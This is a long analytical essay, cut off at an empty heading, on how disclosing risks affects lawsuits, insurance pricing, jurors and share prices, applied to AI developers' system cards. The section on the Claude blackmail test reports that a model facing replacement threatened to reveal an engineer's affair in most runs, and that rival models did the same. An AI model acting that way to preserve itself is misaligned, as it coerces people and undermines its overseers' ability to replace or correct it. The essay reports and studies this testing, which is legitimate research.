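Suppose 1,000 companies are about to report bad news, severe for 200 and mild for 800. A warning makes a lawsuit less likely in both groups, but companies with severe news are much more likely to issue a warning.

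| | Companies that warned | Sued | Companies that stayed silent | Sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe news | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild news | 100 | 1 (1%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 34 (4%) |

Overall, shareholders sue 8% of the companies that warned and about 4% of the others, even though every company that warned reduced its risk. The same pattern could appear in a count of lawsuits against AI developers, because a developer with a dangerous model has more to report, and more people to report it to, than one whose model does little.

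One way around the problem is to look only at companies that shareholders have already sued. Billings and Cedergren report that in Skinner's 1997 study, warnings seemed to lower the cost of settling. This would be expected because damages in these cases depend on how many shares investors bought at an inflated price. If the price is $5 too high and investors buy 100,000 shares a day, 60 days of silence cost them $30 million and 10 days cost them $5 million (ignoring shares that change hands twice).

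### Correcting for the bad news

Comparing companies with equally bad news removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A manager may warn because she has private reasons to expect a lawsuit, so that the threat of the lawsuit causes the warning rather than the warning causing the lawsuit. Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, dealt with this by jointly estimating the effect of litigation risk on disclosure and the effect of disclosure on litigation.

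To separate the two effects, this kind of method needs a factor that makes a company more likely to warn but doesn't otherwise affect whether shareholders sue. A long habit of publishing forecasts might work, but the results are reliable only if the habit doesn't itself attract lawsuits.

After correcting for the selection problem, Field and colleagues found no evidence in 2005 that disclosure triggers lawsuits, and some evidence that it may deter certain types. They also showed that the earlier, contrary finding could have resulted from that problem. Billings and Cedergren reach a more favorable conclusion about warnings but still call the 2005 evidence of deterrence weak.

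Donelson, McInnis and colleagues (2012), in *The Timeliness of Bad Earnings News and Litigation Risk*, used changes in the average of analysts' forecasts to measure how early bad news reached the market by any route. Holding the total amount of bad news constant, they found that companies whose news came out earlier were less likely to be sued, whether the suit ended in a settlement or a dismissal. They think earlier researchers missed this by counting only press releases. An equivalent measure for an AI developer would include blog posts, research papers and briefings as well as the system card.

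Billings and Cedergren also raised the possibility that managers who warn are simply more scrupulous, and that they avoid lawsuits because they don't sell their own shares before the price falls, rather than because they warn. Plaintiffs can use such sales as evidence of scienter (knowledge or recklessness).

The initial sample contained 107,307 quarterly announcements from the decade after October 2000. Of the companies with bad news coming in the next quarter, 74% gave no warning. Even among those that had recently published forecasts, 52% gave none. Managers who sold more shares in the two weeks after an announcement were less likely to have included a warning about the next quarter in it.

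Billings and Cedergren compared companies that had faced earnings-related lawsuits with similar companies that hadn't. Silence and insider selling each raised the risk of a lawsuit, and together they raised it further. Insider selling before a warning usually reduced the warning's benefit but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic's executives now have publicly traded shares, so when they sell could matter in the same way if the company withholds a bad test result.

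Other researchers disagree. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard argued in 2007 that warnings prompt lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) summarizes a study that found that disclosure has been followed by higher litigation costs since Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995. That law requires shareholders to identify each misleading statement and explain why it misled them, generally before they get any discovery. A company that discloses more gives them more statements to challenge. The law may have discouraged disclosure, according to the study.

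The research that deals best with selection mostly favors early warning, though not by a wide margin. But a manager can choose only when investors hear about an earnings shortfall, because it will come out within weeks anyway, whereas an AI developer that finds a dangerous behavior may be able to keep it secret for good. Withholding was slightly cheaper in the stray-password calculation, but if exposure were as certain as it is for earnings, withholding would cost $10 million and publishing $7 million. The securities studies are therefore good evidence about findings that will come out anyway, such as an attack on another company's servers, but much weaker evidence about a failure that only the developer's own testers have seen.

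### What companies publish after a lawsuit

A company may disclose less after lawyers use its own statements against it. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, examined companies involved in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no sign that the companies improved their disclosures afterward, and consistent evidence that the companies gave investors less information.

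Lowry, in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that the drop appeared real but questioned what it meant. She had co-written the 2005 study that found no evidence that disclosure triggered lawsuits, so she had some stake in the answer. Still, her doubt was fair, because a fall in the total could hide a change in the kind of news.

*Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings and colleagues, 2021) examined 654 lawsuits over earnings disclosures, filed from 2001 to 2015, and separated the sued companies' forecasts into those that raised expectations and those that lowered them. Companies issued fewer forecasts overall after the lawsuits, as Rogers and Van Buskirk had found. They cut and delayed their good-news forecasts but issued bad-news forecasts earlier and more often. Many companies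 that had never given forecasts began to do so after being sued.

If AI developers respond in the same way, lawsuits should make them more careful about claiming that a model is safe and quicker to announce its failures. That would be better than the general silence some people predict. But an earnings warning helps a company by lowering expectations, which makes them easier to beat next quarter, and a system card may not help a developer in that way.

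In the same data, shareholders did about equally well whether they alleged silence or weak warnings. Of the 654 complaints, 280 alleged that the company had given no warning, and courts dismissed 51% of those cases. The other 374 alleged that the company's warnings were insufficient, and courts dismissed 54% of them. These figures don't show how many companies in each position avoided a lawsuit altogether. The median settlement was $9.5 million, but a few enormous settlements raised the average to $68.1 million.

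Court rulings have also let researchers study what happens when lawsuits become less likely. Houston and colleagues used a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states. "Lower litigation risk reduces the likelihood and frequency of earnings forecasts," they concluded, as quoted by the American Accounting Association. Billings and colleagues add that only bad-news forecasts fell in that study, while another team, using a different ruling, found that good and bad news both fell. Companies seem to give investors some warnings because they fear being sued for silence. A law that protected AI developers from lawsuits whether or not they published anything could therefore lead them to publish less.

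### What directors' and officers' insurers charge for

Directors' and officers' insurance pays for claims against a company's leaders, including many shareholder lawsuits. Its price is a useful check on how disclosure affects the risk of lawsuits, because insurers lose money if they misjudge which companies will get sued.

Insurers seem to care about the quality of a company's accounts. Cao and Narayanamoorthy (2014), in *Accounting and litigation risk*, studied whether premiums reflect concerns about financial reporting. Their earlier working paper found that insurers charge for accounting risk, but found only limited evidence that premiums depend on the usual measures of corporate governance. This makes sense because accounts follow common rules, so an underwriter can compare two companies line by line. An AI safety framework is more like a governance policy, because each company chooses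 its own terms.

Underwriters also rely on what they learn in private. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, found that underwriters try to judge a company's culture and the character of its managers, partly by meeting them. *Insurers and Lenders as Monitors During Securities Litigation* (2019) found that insurers raise their rates while a lawsuit is pending, almost entirely for companies whose cases later settle. The insurers could evidently tell serious cases from weak ones before outsiders knew the result. They can get information from the company and its lawyers that investors do not see.

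Disclosing insurance details can also attract plaintiffs' lawyers. New York requires companies to disclose what they pay for directors' and officers' insurance, and Donelson, Hopkins and Yust (2018), in *The cost of disclosure regulation*, used the difference between New York companies and others as a natural experiment. A high premium suggests that the policy pays out a lot, which makes the company more attractive to sue. In a summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (2018), the researchers warn that lawyers may choose profitable cases without merit over better cases that look less profitable. This suggests that an AI developer that publishes its insurance limits would mostly be telling lawyers how much money is available, whereas information about what its model does wrong may protect people.

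### Securities lawsuits about AI

Shareholders are filing more lawsuits over AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2023. The 15 cases made up 13% of filings in that half-year, excluding merger lawsuits, but 73% of the market value that defendants lost when the alleged truth came out. A few very large companies account for most of that loss, which measures falls in share prices for any reason, not damages that anyone will pay.

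Counts of "AI-related" lawsuits differ because there is no agreed definition of the term. The consultancy NERA counts 17 for 2025 and 18 for the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counts 21 for 2025. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, count 16, after removing several cases from a Stanford list, including one against SoundHound AI, because the complaints made no specific allegation about AI.

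Most of these lawsuits attack optimism. CRA sorted 87 cases filed from 2021 to March 2026 by what the shareholders said was misleading, and many cases fell into more than one group:

| Subject of the allegedly misleading statements | Cases out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Demand for AI products, or the money they would make | 67 |
| Exaggerated AI abilities ("AI washing") | 37 |
| Limitations or failures of the AI | 25 |
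| Disclosure of AI risks | 24 |

Only about a quarter of the cases concern risk disclosure, and in those, shareholders usually complain that a company said too little. Shah and colleagues describe several in which shareholders accuse a company of presenting a problem as hypothetical after it had already happened. In the case against The Trade Desk, an advertising company, shareholders allege that it kept describing AI risks in general terms while customers were struggling with its new platform.

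A federal appeals court limited this kind of claim in May 2026. In *Smith v. The Gap*, shareholders said the clothing company had warned that it might misjudge demand when it had already done so. According to Cornerstone Research, the court refused to treat every such warning as misleading. Clothing retailers misjudge demand all the time, so no reasonable investor would take the warning to mean that the company hadn't yet done so. The court contrasted these "ubiquitous risks" with risks that depend on a particular event.

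An AI model breaking into another organization's systems looks much more like a particular event. If Anthropic had told investors only that its models *might* do this, after four of them already had, its shareholders would have had a better argument than Gap's shareholders did. Because Anthropic reported the break-ins as facts, shareholders can't say that it presented them as hypothetical.

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives Anthropic a further reason to be thorough. It lets people who buy shares issued under a registration statement sue if the statement contains a material error or leaves out something it had to include, and they don't have to prove that anyone misled them intentionally or recklessly. CRA found Section 11 claims in 22 of its 87 cases, a higher share than in securities class actions generally.

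Few of these cases have ended. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine early rulings on motions to dismiss, and in each the court dismissed some or all of the claims. They found eight settlements, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. The eight range from $1.3 million to $189 million, so the median is a poor predictor of the next settlement. Hardly any of the defendants train frontier models. Most are companies, such as the robotaxi business in the GM case, that sell AI products, use AI or supply the equipment. These counts are weak evidence of how courts would treat a detailed system card.

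### How notification laws made data breaches visible

Cornerstone Research counted only four securities class actions about cybersecurity in 2025 and, for the first time since 2016, none in the first half of 2026. Companies still report breaches often, but the people who sue are mostly customers whose data was exposed, rather than shareholders.

Before 2003, customers seldom found out when a company lost their records. The company could fix the security flaw and say nothing, and victims of identity theft had no way of knowing where the thief had got their details. California's breach notification law, which took effect on July 1, 2003, required companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person had acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them.

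The law had effects well beyond California. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians by letter that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their records. Officials in other states asked about their own residents, and the company then notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures passed similar laws, and by 2018 all 50 states had one.

Laws that required companies to notify people of data breaches created costs that companies could insure. If thieves took the records of 500,000 people, letters at $2 each would cost $1 million, and credit monitoring at $10 each for a tenth of the recipients would add $500,000. The company might also have to pay for lawyers, investigators and lawsuits. A few insurers already sold cyber policies in the late 1990s, but the notification laws gave ordinary businesses such as shops and hospitals a foreseeable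 cost and a reason to insure against it. The growth of online business would have increased demand anyway, so the laws explain only part of the increase.

The notices also built up a public record. Each one gives roughly the same facts, including who lost the data, when, what kind it was and often how many people were affected, so researchers can measure trends in a way that corporate security policies would not allow. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) used a public collection of US breaches to test the common belief that breaches were getting worse. They found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over about ten years. A few huge breaches had created that impression, as one would expect when most breaches are small.

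### Which breaches led to lawsuits

For *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti collected the court records of more than 230 federal data breach lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. They compared the breaches that led to lawsuits with disclosed breaches that didn't. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Defendants also settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss.

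When an event is rare, its odds and its probability change by almost the same factor. If 6% of breaches normally led to a lawsuit, odds six times lower would bring that to about 1%. That is a large reduction for a fairly cheap offer. The hospitals similarly found that people sue less when someone explains an injury and helps them deal with it.

The selection problem applies here too. A company that offers credit monitoring may be better run, or may have a good lawyer who handles everything else well, and those qualities probably explain some of the sixfold difference.

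The study also covers only breaches that became public, so it can't show how many lawsuits disclosure caused. The number must be well above zero, because customers can hardly sue over a breach they've never heard of. Among public breaches, the study shows that most of the variation in lawsuits comes from the harm and from what the company did next. So a developer whose agent has entered 100 organizations' systems should think at least as hard about the help it offers them as about the wording of its incident report.

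### How insurers priced cyber risk

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, checked whether more than a decade of breach notices had given insurers a firm basis for their prices. They read the documents that insurers file with state regulators, which include policy wording, application forms and pricing formulas.

The formulas were mostly simple. An insurer might start with a base price that depended on the applicant's revenue or assets, then adjust it for the industry, the amount of cover, the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) and past claims. Some insurers also adjusted for security practices, and some charged small businesses a flat rate.

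Several insurers admitted that they had little claims data of their own. They had drawn on competitors' prices, other kinds of insurance and outside reports, and filled the gaps with judgment. Application forms had many questions about the kind and amount of data a company held and fewer about its technical defenses.

Breach notices were of limited help in pricing cyber insurance because they record the number of people affected and not the cost, which is recorded in the company's accounts and the insurer's claims files. The threat also changed quickly, and AI is changing at least as fast. Ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, caused losses that had little to do with the number of stolen records. By the last quarter of 2021, according to Marsh, US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher than a year before.

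### Questionnaires and outside scans

Insurers have since tried to judge a company's security before anything goes wrong. They can ask the company about it or scan its internet-facing systems without its cooperation.

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested whether measurements taken from outside an organization's network could predict security incidents. They collected 258 features of organizations' networks, such as badly configured servers and outgoing spam, and trained a program on more than 1,000 reported incidents. It flagged 90% of the organizations that later had an incident and 10% of those that did not.

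Even with those figures, most of the companies the program flags won't have an incident if incidents are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 companies will have an incident this year, the program flags 18 of them and 98 others, so only about 16% of the flagged companies have an incident. An underwriter can still charge the two groups very different premiums, because the chance of a loss is about 16% for flagged companies and about 0.2% for the rest.

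That study predicted publicly reported incidents, not insurance claims. Insurers can compare security data with actual claims. Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its customers, reported in 2024 that businesses with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet had been nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Coalition has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the scanning along with the insurance. Businesses that leave such devices exposed may also be careless in other ways, so the device itself may not cause the claims. That hardly matters for pricing, because an exposed device would still help the insurer identify customers who are more likely to claim.

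Questionnaires can work too, but their value depends on the questions. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers with their insurance claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers had far fewer incidents. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, helped much less unless the company used it everywhere that mattered. An insurer that asks only whether a company uses multi-factor authentication therefore misses most of the useful information.

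Applicants may also give wrong answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A scan has the advantage of not relying on the applicant's answers.

### Why a system card is closer to a narrative

Breach notices and system cards both report problems with technology, but a large collection of breach notices is much more useful to an underwriter than a large collection of system cards.

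| | Breach notices | System cards |
|---|---|---|
| What they report | Events that happened | Mostly behavior in the developer's tests |
| Who defines the event | The legislature | The developer, for most tests |
| Measure of size | Often the number of people affected | A score, or a description |
| Comparable between companies | Largely | Only where developers run the same test |
| Cost of the harm | No | No |

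System cards contain plenty of numbers, but they still work as narratives because each developer chooses what to measure, how to measure it and what to leave out. In the 1980s, the companies in Skinner's study similarly tended to announce good news as a figure or a range and bad news as a general remark. Dana's system card also describes bad news in general terms, with the phrase "sometimes gives dangerous advice."

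A narrative disclosure can increase a developer's legal exposure but do little to reduce the uncertainty in its premium. A plaintiff can use the disclosure without any statistics because she needs to prove only what that developer knew about that model, while an underwriter needs many comparable cases. Standardized records would be more useful to underwriters, though plaintiffs could use them too.

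Insurers could eventually use the test scores in a system card like Coalition's scans, since both measure a weakness before it causes a loss. But Coalition could only show that its scans predicted claims because it had thousands of customers, some with the exposed device and some without. There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to learn from their claims which scores matter. There are enough businesses using AI agents, but those using the same model share a system card, so its scores can't be used to explain why one business has a claim and another doesn't.

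## How jurors, customers and investors judge a company that admits a risk

Jurors, customers and small investors mostly judge a company on whether it was honest and whether it cared. Researchers have tested these reactions for decades, often with mock jurors, who read or hear about a case and say how they would decide it. The results seem to conflict, because people give a company credit for revealing bad news about itself but also punish it for knowing about a danger and carrying on.

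### Mock jurors and the company that did the sums

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a crash that severely burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had an old GM memo that estimated how much it was worth spending to prevent fuel fires. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi asked whether jurors hold such a calculation against a company even when the company does it properly.

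In one experiment, 489 people eligible for jury service read a story about a carmaker. A safer electrical system would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company didn't install it, and courts later awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The company then changed its future designs. After reading standard jury instructions, the participants said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much.

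Each participant read one version of the story. In the first, the company thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant, and made no calculation. In the second, it compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives saved, counting each life at the $800,000 that courts award. In the third, it used $3 million per life, the figure the federal road safety agency used at the time. The change cost $4 million for each life saved, so its cost exceeded its benefit even at the agency's figure.

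A follow-up experiment in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) added two versions and 206 participants. In one version, a staff engineer did the analysis but the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to reinforce doors and make other improvements, and that this time it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the results of both experiments.

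| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, not used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of why such studies help | 76% | $1 million |

Viscusi suspects that jurors wanted the penalty to exceed the $3 million value the company had placed on a life, which would explain why a company that valued lives more highly paid more.

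Avoiding analysis reduced a company's penalty but hardly improved its chance of escaping one, because most participants still wanted to punish it. The last row of the table suggests that an explanation can undo most of the damage. An AI developer could tell a jury what it had changed because of its earlier tests, if it had changed anything.

Viscusi attributes the results partly to hindsight: jurors compare a dead person with a cheap part, while the company had to decide when the death was only a probability. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the findings for the sake of argument but doubts that explanation. In psychology, hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an event was once it has happened. All the participants knew about the deaths, and Viscusi varied only the company's reasons for its decision. Viscusi had no evidence that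 participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that some of the reaction may arise because cost-benefit reasoning conflicts with ordinary ideas of blame. If so, reminding jurors to ignore hindsight would have little effect, because they would object to the calculation even if they put themselves in the company's position.

The experiments are a rough guide to real trials. Exxon paid for much of the research in a book on punitive damages by Viscusi and several colleagues while it was fighting a $5.3 billion award over the *Valdez* oil spill. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticizes the book's methods. In one of the book's largest experiments, a typical case summary had thirteen sentences, and only two of them gave the defendant's arguments. In other experiments, participants decided without discussing the case.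 Vidmar also cites research in which awards changed when the defense proposed its own figure. He wasn't neutral either, since he had helped draft a Supreme Court brief disputing the same research, but his criticism of the one-sided summaries is hard to rebut, and readers can easily check it.

Real juries also award punitive damages much less often than the mock jurors did. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted an average of about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. The mock jurors were given a case in which a court had already found against the company, and most real disputes never reach such a finding.

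### What carmakers learned from their own documents

The best-known risk analysis that hurt the company that made it is Ford's from the 1970s. Ford estimated that a change to its fuel systems would cost $137.5 million and bring benefits of $49.6 million, valuing each death at $200,000. Ford prepared the analysis in response to a proposed safety regulation, and it covered fires after rollovers. But it became famous as proof of Ford's indifference to people in the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. In a lawsuit over one such fire, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later reduced to $3.5 million.

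Readers of a system card may likewise not notice or care that an alarming figure in it came from a test for a danger other than the one that injured the plaintiff.

The engineer who wrote GM's 1973 fuel-fire memo put the value of preventing such fires at about $2.20 per new car, but added that "a human fatality is really beyond value". Twenty years later, a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the death of a driver in a GM truck. According to Viscusi, jurors interviewed afterward kept saying that "they knew." An appeals court overturned that verdict, and the judge in the Malibu case cut the $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. GM's managers and customers had therefore read headlines about awards much larger than the final amounts.

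GM later tried to control how its staff wrote about danger. An internal memo that became public in 2014 listed words to avoid in reports, including "safety," "defect," "problem," "deathtrap," "Titanic" and "you're toast." Another memo discouraged people who drove company cars from writing comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen."

At about the same time, GM was failing to deal with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. GM officials classified the fault as a customer "convenience" issue. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't recall the cars until 2014. By January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 claims for deaths. The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing a death at $9.1 million, so preventing 50 deaths would have been worth $455 million.

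Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, though he says nobody has established the link. The memos do show that a company can keep doing its safety work on paper while making the results harder for its own managers to understand. The word list also failed as legal protection, because it became evidence of the company's attitude. An AI developer that told its testers never to write "deceptive" would risk having that instruction used as evidence in the same way.

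### Telling the bad news first

Trial lawyers have long advised each other to mention a client's weak points before the other side does, a tactic they call stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it on college students.

In the first experiment, 257 students read or heard about an assault trial. One group got no damaging evidence about the defendant, another got it from the prosecutor, and a third got it first from the defense lawyer and then again from the prosecutor. In the second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence trial in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness, and sometimes the witness raised it himself. In both trials the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it hurt disclosed it first. Williams and colleagues' statistical analysis suggested that jurors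 found a side more credible when it did this, and that this affected their verdicts.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the person revealing a damaging fact didn't need to play it down, because mock jurors interpreted it as less damaging on their own. The tactic worked whether or not the opposing lawyer repeated the fact, but it stopped working when that lawyer told the jurors that the tactic had been used on them. It may also depend on limited attention, since in another experiment it reduced guilty verdicts only among mock jurors who couldn't think closely about the evidence.

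Companies seem to get a similar benefit. In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants read about a company in a crisis. They rated the company as more credible when it announced the crisis itself than when somebody else did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

A confession can do more good if it explains what led to it. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about a politician or doctor named Brian who had done something wrong. In the main one, 201 Canadian students learned that Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption, had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some heard this from an oversight committee and others from Brian. In some versions Brian also explained why he was coming forward,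 or described the investigation that had found the donation.

Across the six experiments, both kinds of explanation made Brian seem more trustworthy and credible than a bare confession did, but not more expert. This suggests that an AI developer may gain trust by describing how testers found a failure and why the company decided to publish it, even before it fully understands the cause. But people may still doubt that it can build a safe model. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also point out that the explanation has to be flattering, so a company that confesses because an employee threatened to go to the press gains little by saying so.

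People may judge a corporation differently from an individual. *How to tell the crisis*, a 2025 study of companies that report their own legal violations, found that a company's record of social responsibility influenced how self-reporting affected people's attitudes, their view of the company's ethics and their willingness to invest. Self-reporting had these effects by changing how severe people thought the crisis was and how angry it made them. Culture may matter too. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that disclosing a crisis first may not be equally effective everywhere. A developer with customers around the world therefore can't assume that one announcement will earn the same trust from all of them.

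### How a jury can believe a company and still punish it

In their experiments, Williams and colleagues varied who first revealed the same bad fact, while Viscusi varied what the company had worked out before the same accident. A juror can therefore trust a company more for being candid about a risk and also blame it more for having known about it.

Dana's case, in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice about her heart medicine, could easily lead jurors both to trust the company's witness and to blame the company. If an engineer testifies that the company found the problem, measured it and published it, jurors may believe everything she says about the tests but ask why the company released the model anyway. Her credibility would then hurt her employer, because jurors wouldn't doubt that the managers had the result.

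The developer probably gets no automatic credit at trial for having published its system card a year earlier. In the experiments, jurors' reactions depended on which side first told *them* the bad news. If Dana's lawyer reads the card aloud before the developer's lawyer mentions it, jurors may hear it as something she caught the company doing. The developer's lawyer would do better to begin with it. Dana's lawyer can respond that the company is confessing so that the jury will go easy on it.

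The companies in the story Viscusi gave his mock jurors had calculated a price for lives, and the story didn't describe them publishing the calculation or warning drivers. A test score in a system card is less offensive. An internal message rejecting a safeguard because it would make users chat less is much closer to what angered the jurors, and developers don't normally publish such messages. Much of the danger Viscusi identified therefore comes from how a company made its decision, and publishing the test result neither creates nor removes that danger.

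These reactions affect the earlier calculation about the agent that uses stray passwords. The expected cost there was $7 million for publishing and $6 million for withholding, assuming that a developer that published the result would pay no punitive damages. Suppose instead that jurors would add $20 million because the company knew about the problem and released the agent unchanged. With a 10% chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing would rise to $9 million, and the advantage of withholding would grow from $1 million to $3 million. A developer that repaired the agent before release would have much less to fear from either kind of juror.

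### What share prices respond to

Investors' reactions are easier to measure because share prices reflect them within hours. An event study compares a company's share price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. If a company's shares normally move in line with the market but fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the estimated effect of the announcement is a 3% loss, or $1.5 billion for a company worth $50 billion.

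In June 1989, the US government first published the Toxics Release Inventory, a list of the toxic chemicals that individual factories released or shipped away. Companies had to report the figures in a standard form. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication, and that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions.

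The average loss was small for large industrial companies. Investors already knew that chemical plants pollute, so share prices had to adjust only for pollution they hadn't expected. Hamilton found smaller losses at companies with more hazardous waste sites on the government's Superfund cleanup list. Investors were already familiar with those companies' pollution.

Later editions of the inventory also let investors compare one year with the next and one company with another. *Toxics Release Information* (Madhu Khanna and colleagues, 1998) found that chemical companies' shares fell significantly on the day after publication from 1990 to 1994. Companies that lost more value later released less waste at their own sites but sent more elsewhere, so total waste hardly changed. AI developers might respond similarly to published test scores, by training a model to do better on the familiar tests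 without making it much safer.

Investors also distinguish between kinds of bad news. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found that successful cyberattacks on US companies lowered share prices when attackers took customers' financial information. Shareholders' losses were much larger than the direct cost of the attack. When no such information was taken, there was no significant loss. This suggests that investors worry more about losing customers than about the embarrassment of an attack. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that exposed bank customers' financial information should hurt its developer's share price more than a strange result in a laboratory test.

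In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 8% that day, or about $100 billion. The factual error alone can't explain a fall that large. Investors were trying to judge whether Google had fallen behind Microsoft, which had shown its own AI search product the day before, and the mistake looked like evidence that it had. A single day's share price also can't show how much of the fall was due to the error and how much to the rest of a disappointing product launch.

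Researchers could not run an event study on Anthropic's early system cards because the company had no publicly traded shares. Now that it does, they can measure how the next card affects the share price. Buyers paid $83 a share after Anthropic had given them 93 pages of risk factors, so the price already reflects a good deal of bad news. A new finding should lower it only if the finding is worse than investors expected or worse than what rival developers report.

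### The Claude blackmail test

The most widely reported safety finding Anthropic has published concerns Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In one test, Anthropic told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

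Anthropic reported in the system card that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The model did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as having the same values and being more capable. Anthropic also explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

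TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline." The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed." Both articles described the test, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer. The 84% figure was also misleading out of context, because it came from a scenario that testers had built to produce the behavior.

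In a 2003 experiment, Arpan and Pompper found that journalists considered a company's spokesperson more credible when the company announced its own crisis, but also became more interested in the story. A developer that discloses a risk before others do may therefore get more coverage as well as more trust.

A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta chose it 80% of the time. The comparison gave customers much better information than the system card had, because it showed that they couldn't avoid the problem by switching to another leading developer. It was also unflattering to Anthropic, since Claude tied for the highest rate.

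The story remained tied to Anthropic even after the comparison with rivals' models. When the company's registration statement became public in October 2026, some 17 months after the original system card, IBTimes UK headlined its report "Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans." People may keep associating a finding with the company that published it, even when its rivals' models do the same thing.

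An incident at one developer can also hurt its rivals, as Anthropic warned investors, so companies gain less from being candid about risks. If customers blame AI in general when one company's model fails, even a developer with a good record loses business.

### Promises that outsiders can check

A published commitment creates a different reputational risk, because anyone can compare it with a later version. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, noticed the change and criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before having to meet it.

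The change may have been justified, since stopping a trusted insider is much harder than stopping an outside criminal. But the timing made it look convenient. Critics could complain only because Anthropic had published both versions. A developer that had never described its security in detail could have lowered the same standard unnoticed.

Outsiders can also catch a company that publishes late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a system card, and added one several weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

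In both cases, critics objected to a broken or weakened promise. A developer could avoid such criticism by promising less, and SB 53 does little to prevent this because it requires a framework but not an ambitious one.

### What customers did next

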